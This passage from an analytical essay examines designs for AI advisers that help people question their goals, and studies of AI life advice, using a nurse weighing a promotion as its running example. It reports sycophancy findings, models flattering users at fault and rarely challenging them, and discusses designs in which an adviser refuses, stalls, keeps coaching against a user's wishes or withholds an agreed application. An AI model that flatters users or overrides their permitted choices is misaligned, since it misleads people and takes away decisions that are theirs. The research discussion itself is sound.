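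Meaning Labs reports that this makes the chatbot "significantly wiser", but it gives no figures, and a model did the judging. GPT-4 on its own tended to understand moral situations well but respond to them badly, which may be why reminding it to use what it understood helped. Current models reason at length without such a chain, so the prototype's advantage may have shrunk. The institute also leaves open the important question of whether people could keep checking the values of a system that revised its own policies many times.

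In 2025 another group of researchers tested instructions based on four ideas from Buddhist practice. Mindfulness meant watching one's own reasoning for bias, emptiness meant staying willing to revise every belief and goal, non-duality meant treating one's own interests and other people's as connected, and boundless care meant giving priority to relieving suffering. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, each once on its own and once with each of six added instructions.

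| Added instruction | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflect on possible mistaken beliefs, then answer | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four ideas together | 74.7 |

The top and bottom scores differ by nearly one standard deviation, which is large. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and 40 per cent of the score was for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance. A model told to show compassion will naturally score better on empathy, even if its reply is no safer. The instructions also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. That effect was over seven standard deviations, but instructions saying that self and other are not separate make it obvious that the experimenters wanted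 cooperation.

The test also had little to do with choosing goals. Emptiness, the idea closest to questioning a goal, was the only one whose improvement could easily have been due to chance. In one example, someone asked for the easiest way to impugn a person's moral character. Without instructions, GPT-4o explained how and added a warning, but with all four instructions it proposed fostering understanding and compassion instead. That is a reasonable answer to a malicious request, but a nurse who asked about income and got a paragraph on interconnectedness would probably end the conversation.

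### Checking the request before acting on it

Instructions are only one of the things in a conversation that influence a model's output, and the model may not follow them. The separate layer Chang proposes would avoid this problem. Chang describes its four components in general terms. The request to clean up a repository shows how they might work together.

The request first goes to the Structural Utility Transform, which replaces the original objective U with a revised one:

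U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

H, R and I stand for the layer's three checks, on time horizon, people affected and irreversible loss. For the coding agent, U might be to have as few untidy files as possible. Looking a year ahead would show that the tests matter, because the team will need them whenever it changes the code. Considering other people would include colleagues who rely on an old script the user has never opened. Checking for permanent losses would distinguish files with a saved history, which the team can restore, from a colleague's unsaved notes. U′ might then be to remove clutter while keeping all the tests and anything that exists in only one copy.

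The Moral Admissibility Interface then checks the proposed actions for deception, people left out of decisions that affect them, restrictions on people's ability to choose, power without accountability, and anything that would stop people from challenging the result later. Deleting the old script without telling the colleagues who use it would fail this check, as would reporting "success" without mentioning the deletions. An action that causes some harm can still pass, as surgery does when the patient has agreed to it and the benefit is proportionate.

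If the two components disagree or there isn't enough evidence, the Arbitration and Escalation Controller takes over. It can suspend the work, ask for more checks, pass the decision to someone else, refuse, or choose a temporary action that people can reverse. For example, the agent might move doubtful files into a separate folder and ask the user about them. Similarly, the nurse could ask the hospital for a few more days before replying to the offer.

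The Value Revision Channel lets people authorise changes to the rules of the other three components. After a few such questions, the team might decide that the agent may always delete temporary files but needs a second person's approval to delete a test. The channel also makes some rules harder to change when people are likely to misjudge. A developer who wanted to switch off the tests at midnight before a deadline would find the rule against it hard to change until morning.

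The design is attractive because it would catch the agent's mistakes at several points. But Chang leaves the hardest part, how T turns "clean up the repository" into something better, for later work. Chang gives no formulas for the six measures the layer is supposed to compute, and reports no tests. The layer also relies on software that can identify, for each system it governs, who an action affects and whether the action can be reversed. Chang acknowledges that such software may not exist everywhere.

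A computer can fairly easily check whether a deletion in the repository is reversible, because programmers normally keep a history of every saved file. That check is limited, though, because the team could restore the deleted tests but might not notice for months that they were missing. The nurse's case is harder because nothing records what the nurse would lose by leaving the ward. The layer would have to learn from the nurse that bedside care matters and judge whether a person can come back to it after three years in an office. To do that, it would already need the understanding it is meant to add to the system beneath it.

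### Written standards for the whole model

Chang contrasts this layer with methods that use written principles to criticise and filter a model's replies. The largest developers rely heavily on written standards, and the rewriting step in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments shows how much such standards can affect training.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a person wants from the exchange (their immediate desires) and the deeper aims behind the request (their final goals). Claude should interpret immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Claude should also respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives and give weight to their long-term well-being.

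Anthropic uses "final goals" more loosely than philosophers do, since hardly anyone wants a working program for its own sake. Claude could follow this guidance by learning only that the nurse wants a higher income to pay for a bigger house. The attention to well-being gives Claude a reason to ask about the evenings too. Respect for autonomy then means helping with the application if the nurse still wants the job. Anthropic judges dependence on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Because this test is a form of reflective endorsement, the dependence itself may influence the answer.

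OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the basis for the others. A model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and it should usually treat people's instructions as the best evidence of what they value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed advice on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers.

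Both companies therefore want a model to look beyond the literal request, but they give it different reasons to do so. If an instruction is the best evidence of what the nurse values, an adviser needs a specific reason to doubt it, such as a remark about missing the children. Anthropic makes well-being a separate consideration, so Claude could raise the subject without such a remark. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI's values of care and human agency could lead its model to do the same.

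Naming the values also doesn't settle how much concern for someone's well-being should count against a clear instruction. The model has to judge that in each case, and its judgement comes from training as well as from the text. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Either document is therefore evidence of what the company is aiming for, but evidence of what the model does has to come from elsewhere.

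### A mode that people can switch on

General standards have to suit both people who want a quick answer and people making a difficult decision. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they optimise and test for users' long-term well-being. They accept that immediate approval is a reasonable target for tasks like coding and summarising, but it is a poor target for life advice, because people often give the most approval to what they wanted to hear.

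Users of this mode would choose one of three roles for the system. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the matter through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the nurse asked for help maximising income, the concierge would write a polished application, the collaborator would discuss both jobs, and the coach would probably ask an awkward question about the children. When the system disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or choose another role.

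The system would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, mention the pattern, and ask whether the user would prefer it to play a different role.

Developers can easily add a menu of roles to an existing product, but Anderson and colleagues argue that they need to change the training too, because a coach built on a model trained for approval would keep sliding back towards agreement. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest who sends mixed signals likes them. Replying "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the person from facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not detect this.

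They describe three kinds of training signal that might. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how they turned out, for instance by whether people later felt regret or greater clarity. Between these is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. In a simplified form, the system's reward for each turn is the change in that prediction:

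reward for a turn = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Suppose the predicted outcome for the nurse starts at 0.4. The coach asks how often the nurse misses dinner now, which annoys the nurse but raises the prediction to 0.5. The nurse's answer makes the choice clearer, and the coach's next reply raises the prediction to 0.7. The coach is rewarded for each increase, 0.1 and then 0.2, so it gets credit for a good question even though the nurse disliked it. The rewards add up to 0.3, the difference between the first and last predictions, so the coach gains nothing by prolonging the conversation.

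This spreads a late reward over earlier turns, but Anderson and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify which outcome to predict. They suggest reduced regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They would measure some of these by asking people who had agreed to be contacted days or weeks later. Researchers could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

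### Is well-being just another fixed objective?

Each of these outcomes is a proxy, and a system that maximised one could give bad advice. Suppose that 30 of every 100 nurses who move into management regret it and the other 70 are delighted, while only 10 of every 100 who stay on the ward regret staying and the rest are mildly content. A system trained to minimise regret would tell every nurse to stay. A system trained to maximise progress towards goals could also fail, because if a nurse's stated goal was a higher income, it would score well by raising that income even if doing so didn't serve the nurse's deeper values.

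Anderson and colleagues have partly anticipated this. They want separate targets instead of a single score, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. The balance between the targets would depend on the situation and the user's chosen role. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies to whatever the targets omit, but a list that includes relationships, beliefs and the user's agency omits much less than income alone would.

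The user's freedom to overrule the system is also a real but limited protection. The nurse can reject a suggestion, change the goal under discussion or leave the mode. But none of this changes what the developers rewarded during training, when someone decided what counts as a good outcome, so the mode still installs another fixed objective, though a much better one than approval or pay. The objective would be less fixed if people were asked at follow-up what they had hoped the decision would do for them, and whether they still thought that was the right thing to hope for. Their answers would be harder to turn into a reward, which is probably an advantage.

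Some critics object that any such mode imposes the developers' idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode is optional and reversible and that its aims are stated openly, but they concede that labels and defaults can still steer people. A company that offers "standard" and "well-being" modes hints at which one a sensible person would choose. They would require companies to disclose what each mode optimises and to repeat the tests after every major update. Other critics object that following people up for weeks is intrusive and produces noisy data. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult, but note that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run and gets less scrutiny.

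### What each design asks of the nurse

The designs could be combined. A company might well train a model on good reasons, give it written standards and sell it with a coach mode. The designs differ in how much work they leave to the user, and in what would happen if the user didn't do that work.

| Design | What it needs from the user | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | A quick judgement of each reply | The model learns to sound wise |
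| Imitating wise people | Choosing whom to consult and weighing their disagreements | The nurse listens only to the adviser who agrees, or a faithful copy gives advice that suited someone else's life |
| Training on reasons | An honest account of the situation | Good habits learned on ethical dilemmas don't carry over to ordinary choices |
| Instructions to reflect | Patience with longer replies | The model adopts a reflective tone and leaves the goal alone |
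| Chang's layer | Answers when the system stops to ask, and a part in revising its rules | It overlooks someone the decision affects, or interrupts so often that people switch it off |
| Written standards | Enough context to reveal the aims behind a request | The model gives well-being more or less weight than the person would want |
| Well-being mode | Choosing a role and answering follow-up questions | It steers people towards whatever they are least likely to complain about later |

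The designs that require the least input from the nurse are the easiest to use, but they give the nurse the fewest chances to notice a mistake. Requiring more input works only if the nurse has the energy to respond. Almost anyone would choose the concierge at the end of a night shift with the application due in the morning.

One way around this would be to let people choose in advance. On a quiet day, the nurse could tell the system to act as a coach for any decision about jobs, and to wait until the next day before accepting an instruction to stop. This combines Anderson and colleagues' roles with Chang's idea of protecting some rules from hasty revision. But it conflicts with the promise that users can change modes whenever they like, so the delay would have to be short and requested by the nurse. Even then, if the form really were due the next morning, the nurse would still have to fill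 it in while the system kept coaching them against their wishes.

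## Does AI advice help people live by their values?

A nurse who had asked in advance for a coach might resent it on the night the form was due but be grateful for it two years later. Researchers can learn which advice people come to value only by following them over time, and they have done little of that. They know much more about how often people ask AI systems for guidance, whether people act on it, and how they feel afterwards.

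### How often people ask

Estimates of how often people ask AI for guidance depend heavily on what counts as guidance. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and exercise plans, was the most common use. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 1.9 per cent would be roughly 50 million a day.

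Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, a definition closer to the nurse's case. These made up about 6 per cent of a sample of 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Of the guidance conversations, 27 per cent were about health and 26 per cent about careers. In 22 per cent, people mentioned having also looked for support elsewhere, and some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford a professional.

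An earlier study by Miles McCain and colleagues at the company classed 2.9 per cent of conversations as "affective", according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). That category included companionship and romantic roleplay as well as relationship advice, coaching and counselling, so the two figures don't show that requests for guidance doubled in a year. In a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support.

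These counts don't distinguish people who ask how to reach a goal from people who ask whether to have it. A nurse who asks how to maximise income and a nurse who asks what the money is for would both be counted as asking career questions.

### Four different kinds of success

Suppose an adviser recommends the management post. The nurse could follow the advice, get the job, and feel better because the bills are easier to pay, but still conclude after two years that it was the wrong goal. Another nurse might ignore the recommendation, feel wretched for a month while deciding, and choose a goal they never regret. Artificial wisdom is mainly about whether people choose goals they go on to endorse, which is the hardest of these outcomes to measure.

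### Do people follow the advice?

People mostly say they follow personal advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then assigned each person to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

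In eight of the nine versions, the model discussed the chosen subject. These versions differed in whether the researchers told the model to put safety first, whether they told it to suggest specific actions, and whether they gave it the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the same model about their hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

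By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. People followed advice about careers less often (64.8 per cent) than advice about health (73.0 per cent). Giving the model personal details raised the overall rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues had AI graders estimate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60 per cent of people followed even the advice with the highest stakes. If the nurse is typical, they may be about as likely to follow advice to resign from the ward as advice to update a CV.

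These are people's own reports, though, and some of them had probably planned to do the same thing anyway. People also seem to pay attention to the reasons they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when it justified the advice badly. This protects them only partly, because an adviser can give good reasons for taking the better-paid job even if nobody has asked whether pay is what matters.

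### Do they feel better?

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had talked about hobbies. At follow-up the gap was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those who had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. People who act on suggestions may just be more ready to make changes.

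The trial can't show that the advice was useless, because everyone in it talked to GPT-4o and no group faced a similar problem without AI. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a failing relationship will probably feel worse than someone who has been discussing gardening, however good the advice was. Two or three weeks is also a short time in which to see the benefits of a decision about work. A nurse who chose well could still be exhausted three weeks into a new job.

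Products designed for well-being have had somewhat better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an app called Flourish, students with the app had a greater increase in positive feelings and a faster drop in loneliness than a control group. Their negative feelings did not change. McCain and colleagues noticed that people's language often grew more positive during a conversation with Claude, but McCain told Axios that the team couldn't claim any lasting emotional benefit.

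### When a pleasing reply changes what people intend

Some AI replies please people but lead them away from things they care about. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. On average, the models also told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

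They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had adjusted to be sycophantic or not.

| Difference that sycophancy made | Someone else's dispute | Their own conflict |
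|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |

The sycophantic models mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the result. Participants also trusted these models more and were more willing to use them again, which is what the paper means by dependence. They stated this intention straight after a conversation, and nobody checked whether they did return more often or apologised less.

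Both groups talked to an AI or read its responses, so the experiments don't show that people would do better without one. They do show that an AI behavior that developers control can change what people intend to do about a relationship, and that users prefer the version that leaves them less willing to repair it. If the nurse had quarrelled with a sister over who looks after their parents, a model trained on the nurse's ratings would tend to take the nurse's side, even if the nurse cared far more about the sister than about being right.

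### Does a coach help people reach their goals?

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné compared an AI coach with written reflection. They asked 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their background, their priorities and what energised them, and checked whether each goal was something they wanted or only felt they should do. A third group discussed similar questions for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach based on Claude Sonnet.

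The researchers analysed the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back two weeks later.

| | No support | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards goals (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals that were not about work | 13% | 11% | 40% |

The coach clearly helped more than no support, by about a third of a standard deviation, but its lead over the written questions could easily be due to chance. Its distinctive effect was to make people feel more accountable to it. In Schimpf and colleagues' statistical model, this feeling appeared to help people make progress. The much greater specificity fits the results of an earlier experiment, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), which also tested chatbots that help people formulate goals.

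Feeling accountable helps people pursue any goal, including a mistaken one. If the nurse told Leon that the goal was to earn more, a promise to check in after two weeks might lead the nurse to finish the application for the management post.

For *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, and watched them use the free version of ChatGPT to plan long-term projects such as getting fitter or starting a career. Participants liked how it broke a large aim into steps, suggested ideas and kept them motivated. But they often found its plans generic or idealised, and wanted them to acknowledge the possibility of failure. Its overconfidence sometimes left participants less certain.

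Wang and Liu distinguish being unsure how to reach a goal from being unsure what one wants to achieve. Their method suited the first problem better, because participants settled on a topic with the researcher first and some used a prepared prompt that already contained the goal. Each session lasted about two hours, so the study didn't show whether the plans worked.

### Do the goals fit the person?

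Psychologists have a standard measure that comes nearer to this question. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot called a goal self-concordant if a person pursues it out of interest or conviction rather than pressure. To measure this, researchers ask people to rate four reasons for pursuing a goal, each from 1 to 5: they enjoy it (intrinsic), they believe it is important (identified), they would feel guilty or ashamed otherwise (introjected), or other people or circumstances demand it (external). Then:

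self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

The nurse might rate the reasons for seeking promotion at 2, 3, 4 and 4, for a score of −3. The reasons for keeping some clinical work might be rated 5, 5, 2 and 1, for a score of +7. An adviser that saw only the first score would have reason to ask whether the nurse or someone else wanted the promotion.

Schimpf and colleagues used this measure and found that the coach made no difference to scores, which were about the same in all three groups. The overall average was 1.9 on a scale from −8 to +8, and scores did not predict progress. The researchers point out that everyone had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement, and that self-concordance may matter more over months than over two weeks.

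Another of their results is more encouraging. The researchers had told Leon to help with career goals but to follow people's lead if something else mattered more to them, and 40 per cent of the goals were not about work. People who set at least one such goal with Leon had higher self-concordance than those who set only career goals. This could mean that conversation helps people notice priorities they had neglected, or just that people feel less pressure about their families and hobbies than about their jobs. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and they did not randomly assign people to set personal goals.

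Self-concordance also has the same weakness as later approval, since an assistant that had changed someone's values would still score perfectly. And it doesn't show whether the person will still want the goal in two years.

Some newer systems try to start from values. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) built a coach for university students that asks about values first and uses the answers to establish why each goal matters. It draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to act on their values despite difficult thoughts and feelings. It also adapts a questionnaire in which people judge how closely their actions match their values in areas such as education, relationships, health and leisure. Students can revise, shrink or pause a goal at later check-ins, and the system puts reminders in their calendars.

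This is close to what an adviser for the nurse would need, especially in repeatedly comparing what people say they value with what they have been doing. But Shah and colleagues tried GROW with 30 undergraduates for one week. That is long enough to learn how students use such a coach, but not whether they would stand by their goals at the end of their degrees.

*AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026), a conference poster, looked at values more directly in a small experiment with 111 Chinese university students. Students who reasoned with an AI guide became clearer about their values and felt more authentic and more in control of their lives. Oddly, a questionnaire with similar prompts, rather than the AI guide, improved the quality of students' reasoning. As with the values cards, feeling clearer does not show that people are right about their values, and the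 poster does not report what the students did afterward.

### A coach that left people less settled

The trial that came closest to measuring endorsement had a discouraging result. Soh and colleagues had young adults spend four days choosing a career goal, picking an obstacle to tackle, planning steps and imagining their future selves. Half did this by talking with GPT-4o, and half answered nearly the same questions in an online form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and analyses all 17,930 turns of the conversations to find out what went wrong.

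In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the AI identified less with their commitments, or felt less strongly that the choice was their own. They had more doubts about their careers and a weaker sense of purpose and meaning. They were also more flexible about careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely. All these differences were small, at most 0.13 standard deviations.

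More doubt can be a good outcome. If the nurse began by taking the management post for granted, some doubt would be a sign that the adviser was working. But the programme was meant to help people explore and then commit, and the plain form was slightly better at helping them commit, with almost no drawback.

The transcripts suggest a reason. The form asked for each decision once, whereas the AI asked again when people hesitated. In one exchange, paraphrased by Nepal and colleagues, a participant says that combining two approaches would be best. The model agrees, then immediately asks which one they would realistically try first. Among the 107 participants with complete data, those the AI pressed most often to choose ended with the most doubt. Hesitant people may have drawn more questions, so this doesn't prove that the questions caused the doubt. Still, it fits Flanigan and Si's advice to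 let people say they are undecided, and it suggests an adviser should let the nurse leave a hard choice open for a while.

Nepal and colleagues also compared the model's behaviour with its instructions. It mostly kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. The instruction not to be "overly agreeable" had much less effect, and the model praised or reassured people in 52 per cent of its turns. It was also told to challenge people gently, but did so in only 1.2 per cent of turns. More than half the participants finished all four days without being challenged once. A company could therefore sell the nurse a coach that never challenges her, and neither of them would notice without reading the transcripts.

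The praise in the career trial had no detectable link to any outcome. Nearly everyone received a lot of it, so there was little contrast to detect, and telling someone "that's a solid plan" may be harmless when the plan is solid. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whose results seem to conflict with this, differed in both respects because they randomly assigned people to responses with or without sycophancy and asked about quarrels where the user was probably at fault.

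### How far do results on older models carry over?

Few of these studies used a recent model, and none fully covers the four outcomes.

| Study | AI system | Followed advice | Reached goal | Felt better | Endorsed the goal later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76% said so | – | No more than after talking about hobbies | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | A model adjusted to flatter or not | Intentions only | – | – | – |
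| Schimpf and colleagues | Claude Sonnet | – | More than with no support, about the same as with written questions | – | Self-concordance unchanged at the start |
| Soh and colleagues | GPT-4o | – | – | Slightly less sense of purpose | Slightly less sense that the choice was their own |
| Wang and Liu | Free ChatGPT | – | – | Some felt more motivated | – |

Results that depend on human habits should stay valid for a long time. People will probably still feel accountable to something that talks to them and dislike being pressed for an answer. They may even follow advice more readily as it becomes more fluent and draws on months of earlier conversations instead of a short questionnaire.

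How much a model flatters people can change with each release. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations that sought guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. The company then trained newer models on invented examples of users pushing back. When models had to continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two versions, and a Claude model did the grading, but a drop of that size suggests that Cheng and colleagues' figures for 2025 models no longer describe the best ones.

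However, newer models do not always give better-rated advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, published in late 2025, experts preferred advice from language models to the most popular advice on Reddit, but they rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. A model that flatters less may also still fail to help people consider their values. It might tell the nurse frankly that the application is weak and help to improve it, but never ask about the children.

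### A trial that would test the claim

A direct test would recruit people who are about to choose a goal that will shape several years, such as a promotion, a new qualification or a move abroad. Before they spoke to any AI, they would write down what matters to them and why, with examples from their own lives. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of three kinds of help:

- an AI adviser that asks what the goal is for before helping with it
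- the same model, told to accept the stated goal and help the person achieve it
- a written form containing the adviser's main questions

Comparing the two AI groups would show whether questioning the goal makes a difference. The form is needed because written questions did about as well as the coach in one trial and slightly better in another.

After six months and again after two years, the researchers would ask people separately whether they had followed the advice, what progress they had made and how they felt. An interviewer who did not know which kind of help each person had received would then ask whether, in hindsight, their goal had been the right one. People who had turned down an opportunity would get the same question, because otherwise an adviser could score well just by talking everyone out of taking risks.

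People might still approve of their goal after two years because the adviser influenced them. So a separate panel, also unaware of who had received which help, would read what each person wrote at the start and judge how well the chosen goal fitted it. If someone approves of a goal that fits their earlier values, the advice probably served them well. If they approve of one that doesn't fit, they may have grown or the adviser may have steered them. The researchers couldn't tell which in any single case, but they could check whether people approved of goals that didn't fit much more often with the AI than with the form.

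The trial would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who endorse their goal. If 60 per cent endorsed their goal with the obedient model and 66 per cent with the questioning one, each group would need about 1,010 people at the end. To allow for a quarter dropping out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,000 people in all, less than twice as many as Luettgau and colleagues had. If the shares were 60 and 70 per cent, about 350 per group would be enough.

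The researchers would also need to read the transcripts, as Nepal and colleagues did. Otherwise a finding of no difference might only mean that the questioning adviser had stopped asking questions. The model would be obsolete by the time the two-year results came in, but the transcripts would show what it asked and when, which would still apply to its successors.

Anderson and colleagues observe that companies rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after Claude gives them guidance. That would be a useful start, but interviews alone could not show what the nurse would have chosen without the guidance.

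## What are the objections to relying on a wise adviser?

Even if an adviser did well in such a trial, people could have good reasons not to rely on it. They might stop thinking for themselves, accept judgements they can't check, or end up with the adviser's values in place of their own. How much these risks matter depends partly on what the adviser does when it disagrees with someone. If it concludes that the nurse should stay on the ward, it can advise against the management post and leave the decision to the nurse. It can refuse to help with the application, which the nurse could then write alone. Or it can override the nurse, for instance by not sending an application it had agreed to send.

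### Losing the habit of judgement

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that even if AI made fairer decisions than people do, people would lose practical wisdom because they no longer exercised it. They draw on Aristotle's ideas that living well largely consists in reasoning well and that people learn to judge well through practice. For example, someone who gets a letter asking for money for police officers' orphans has to consider whether the appeal is honest, what they owe this month, what they have already given, and how this cause compares with others. People become generous by making many decisions like this. If software makes the decisions instead, people lose the practice, even if the money goes to the right causes.

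Their main example is a Pennsylvania judge, Lois Forer. A man lost his job, panicked about feeding his family, and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him 11 months instead of the two-year minimum and had him go out to work during the day. He served the sentence and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned, because she no longer wanted to be a judge if she couldn't use her own judgment.

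In Forer's case, a rule overrode her judgement. An adviser that asks the nurse what the money is for leaves the judgement to the nurse, who may think harder than they would alone. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that make decisions for people. It still applies somewhat to advice, because a nurse who asks an AI system about every extra shift gets less practice at weighing money against tiredness. Eisikovits and Feldman suspect that a loss of judgement at work would spread to private life, but they have no measurements of this.

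They also worry that apps for tracking sleep, diet and heart rate make people preoccupied with themselves, when good judgement develops through dealing with others. An adviser that kept talking about the nurse's deeper values could have the same effect. It would do better to ask how the move would affect the children and the ward.

### Defer or heed?

A critic could reply that people should let a machine judge if it judges better than they do, since bad judgements hurt people. Tsai and Ku consider the strongest form of this reply by imagining a perfect superintelligence, one that is safe and far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They compare three principles for dealing with it.

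| Principle | What a person should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fulfilment | Use their own reason as much as possible | Reasoning is part of living well |
| Epistemic deference | Adopt the machine's opinion whenever feasible | Its opinions are more likely to be true |
| Epistemic heed | Use their own reason as much as possible, and pay careful attention to the machine's opinion | People should reason for themselves, but they make mistakes |

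A nurse who followed Bostrom's principle of deference would let the machine's opinion replace their own reasons, so they would have believed the opposite if the machine had recommended it. Tsai and Ku prefer a principle of heed, under which the nurse thinks the question through, studies the machine's opinion and the reasoning behind it, compares these with their own, and then decides. They answer the complaint that this wastes effort when the machine is right anyway by pointing out that people often walk or run to places they could reach faster by other means, because they want the exercise.

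That explains why the nurse should think, but not what to do if the nurse and the machine still disagree. Tsai and Ku say people should take the machine's superior position seriously and tend to follow its advice when its superiority is evident. They treat heeding as a skill and offer no fixed procedure for it. But a perfect machine's superiority would presumably always be evident, so heeding it would nearly always lead to the same decision as deferring to it. The machine would in effect make the choice, even though the nurse had practised thinking it through.

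Heed makes more difference when the adviser is imperfect. Suppose the nurse and the adviser independently answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is right about 80 of them and the nurse about 60. On average, the results would be:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 48 | 12 |
| Nurse wrong | 32 | 8 |

A nurse who always deferred would get 80 right, and one who ignored the advice would get 60. They disagree on 44 questions, and the adviser is right about 32 of those, so a nurse with no other information should defer. But if the nurse studies the adviser's reasons, she might correctly reject its answer in 8 of the 12 cases where only she was right, and wrongly reject it in 4 of the 32 where only the adviser was right. Adding the 48 questions both would get right, she then gets 48 + 28 + 8 = 84. Heed therefore produces better answers than deference only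 if people can tell which advice to reject, and that takes the judgement Eisikovits and Feldman fear people will lose. Tsai and Ku cite evidence that people tend to trust AI even when its advice is wrong.

The example also assumes that every question has an answer for both of them to find. The adviser may well know better than the nurse how many new managers regret the move, and the nurse can reasonably defer to it on that. It is much less clear that the adviser knows better whether bedside care should matter more than money, because the answer may depend on what the nurse settles on after thinking about it. Tsai and Ku quote the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who thinks that people can answer many medical and financial questions by trusting an expert, but that deeper choices require "rational guidance beyond deference". When the nurse and the adviser still disagree, they should first find out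 whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters. If they disagree about what matters, heed does not require the nurse to accept the adviser's judgment.

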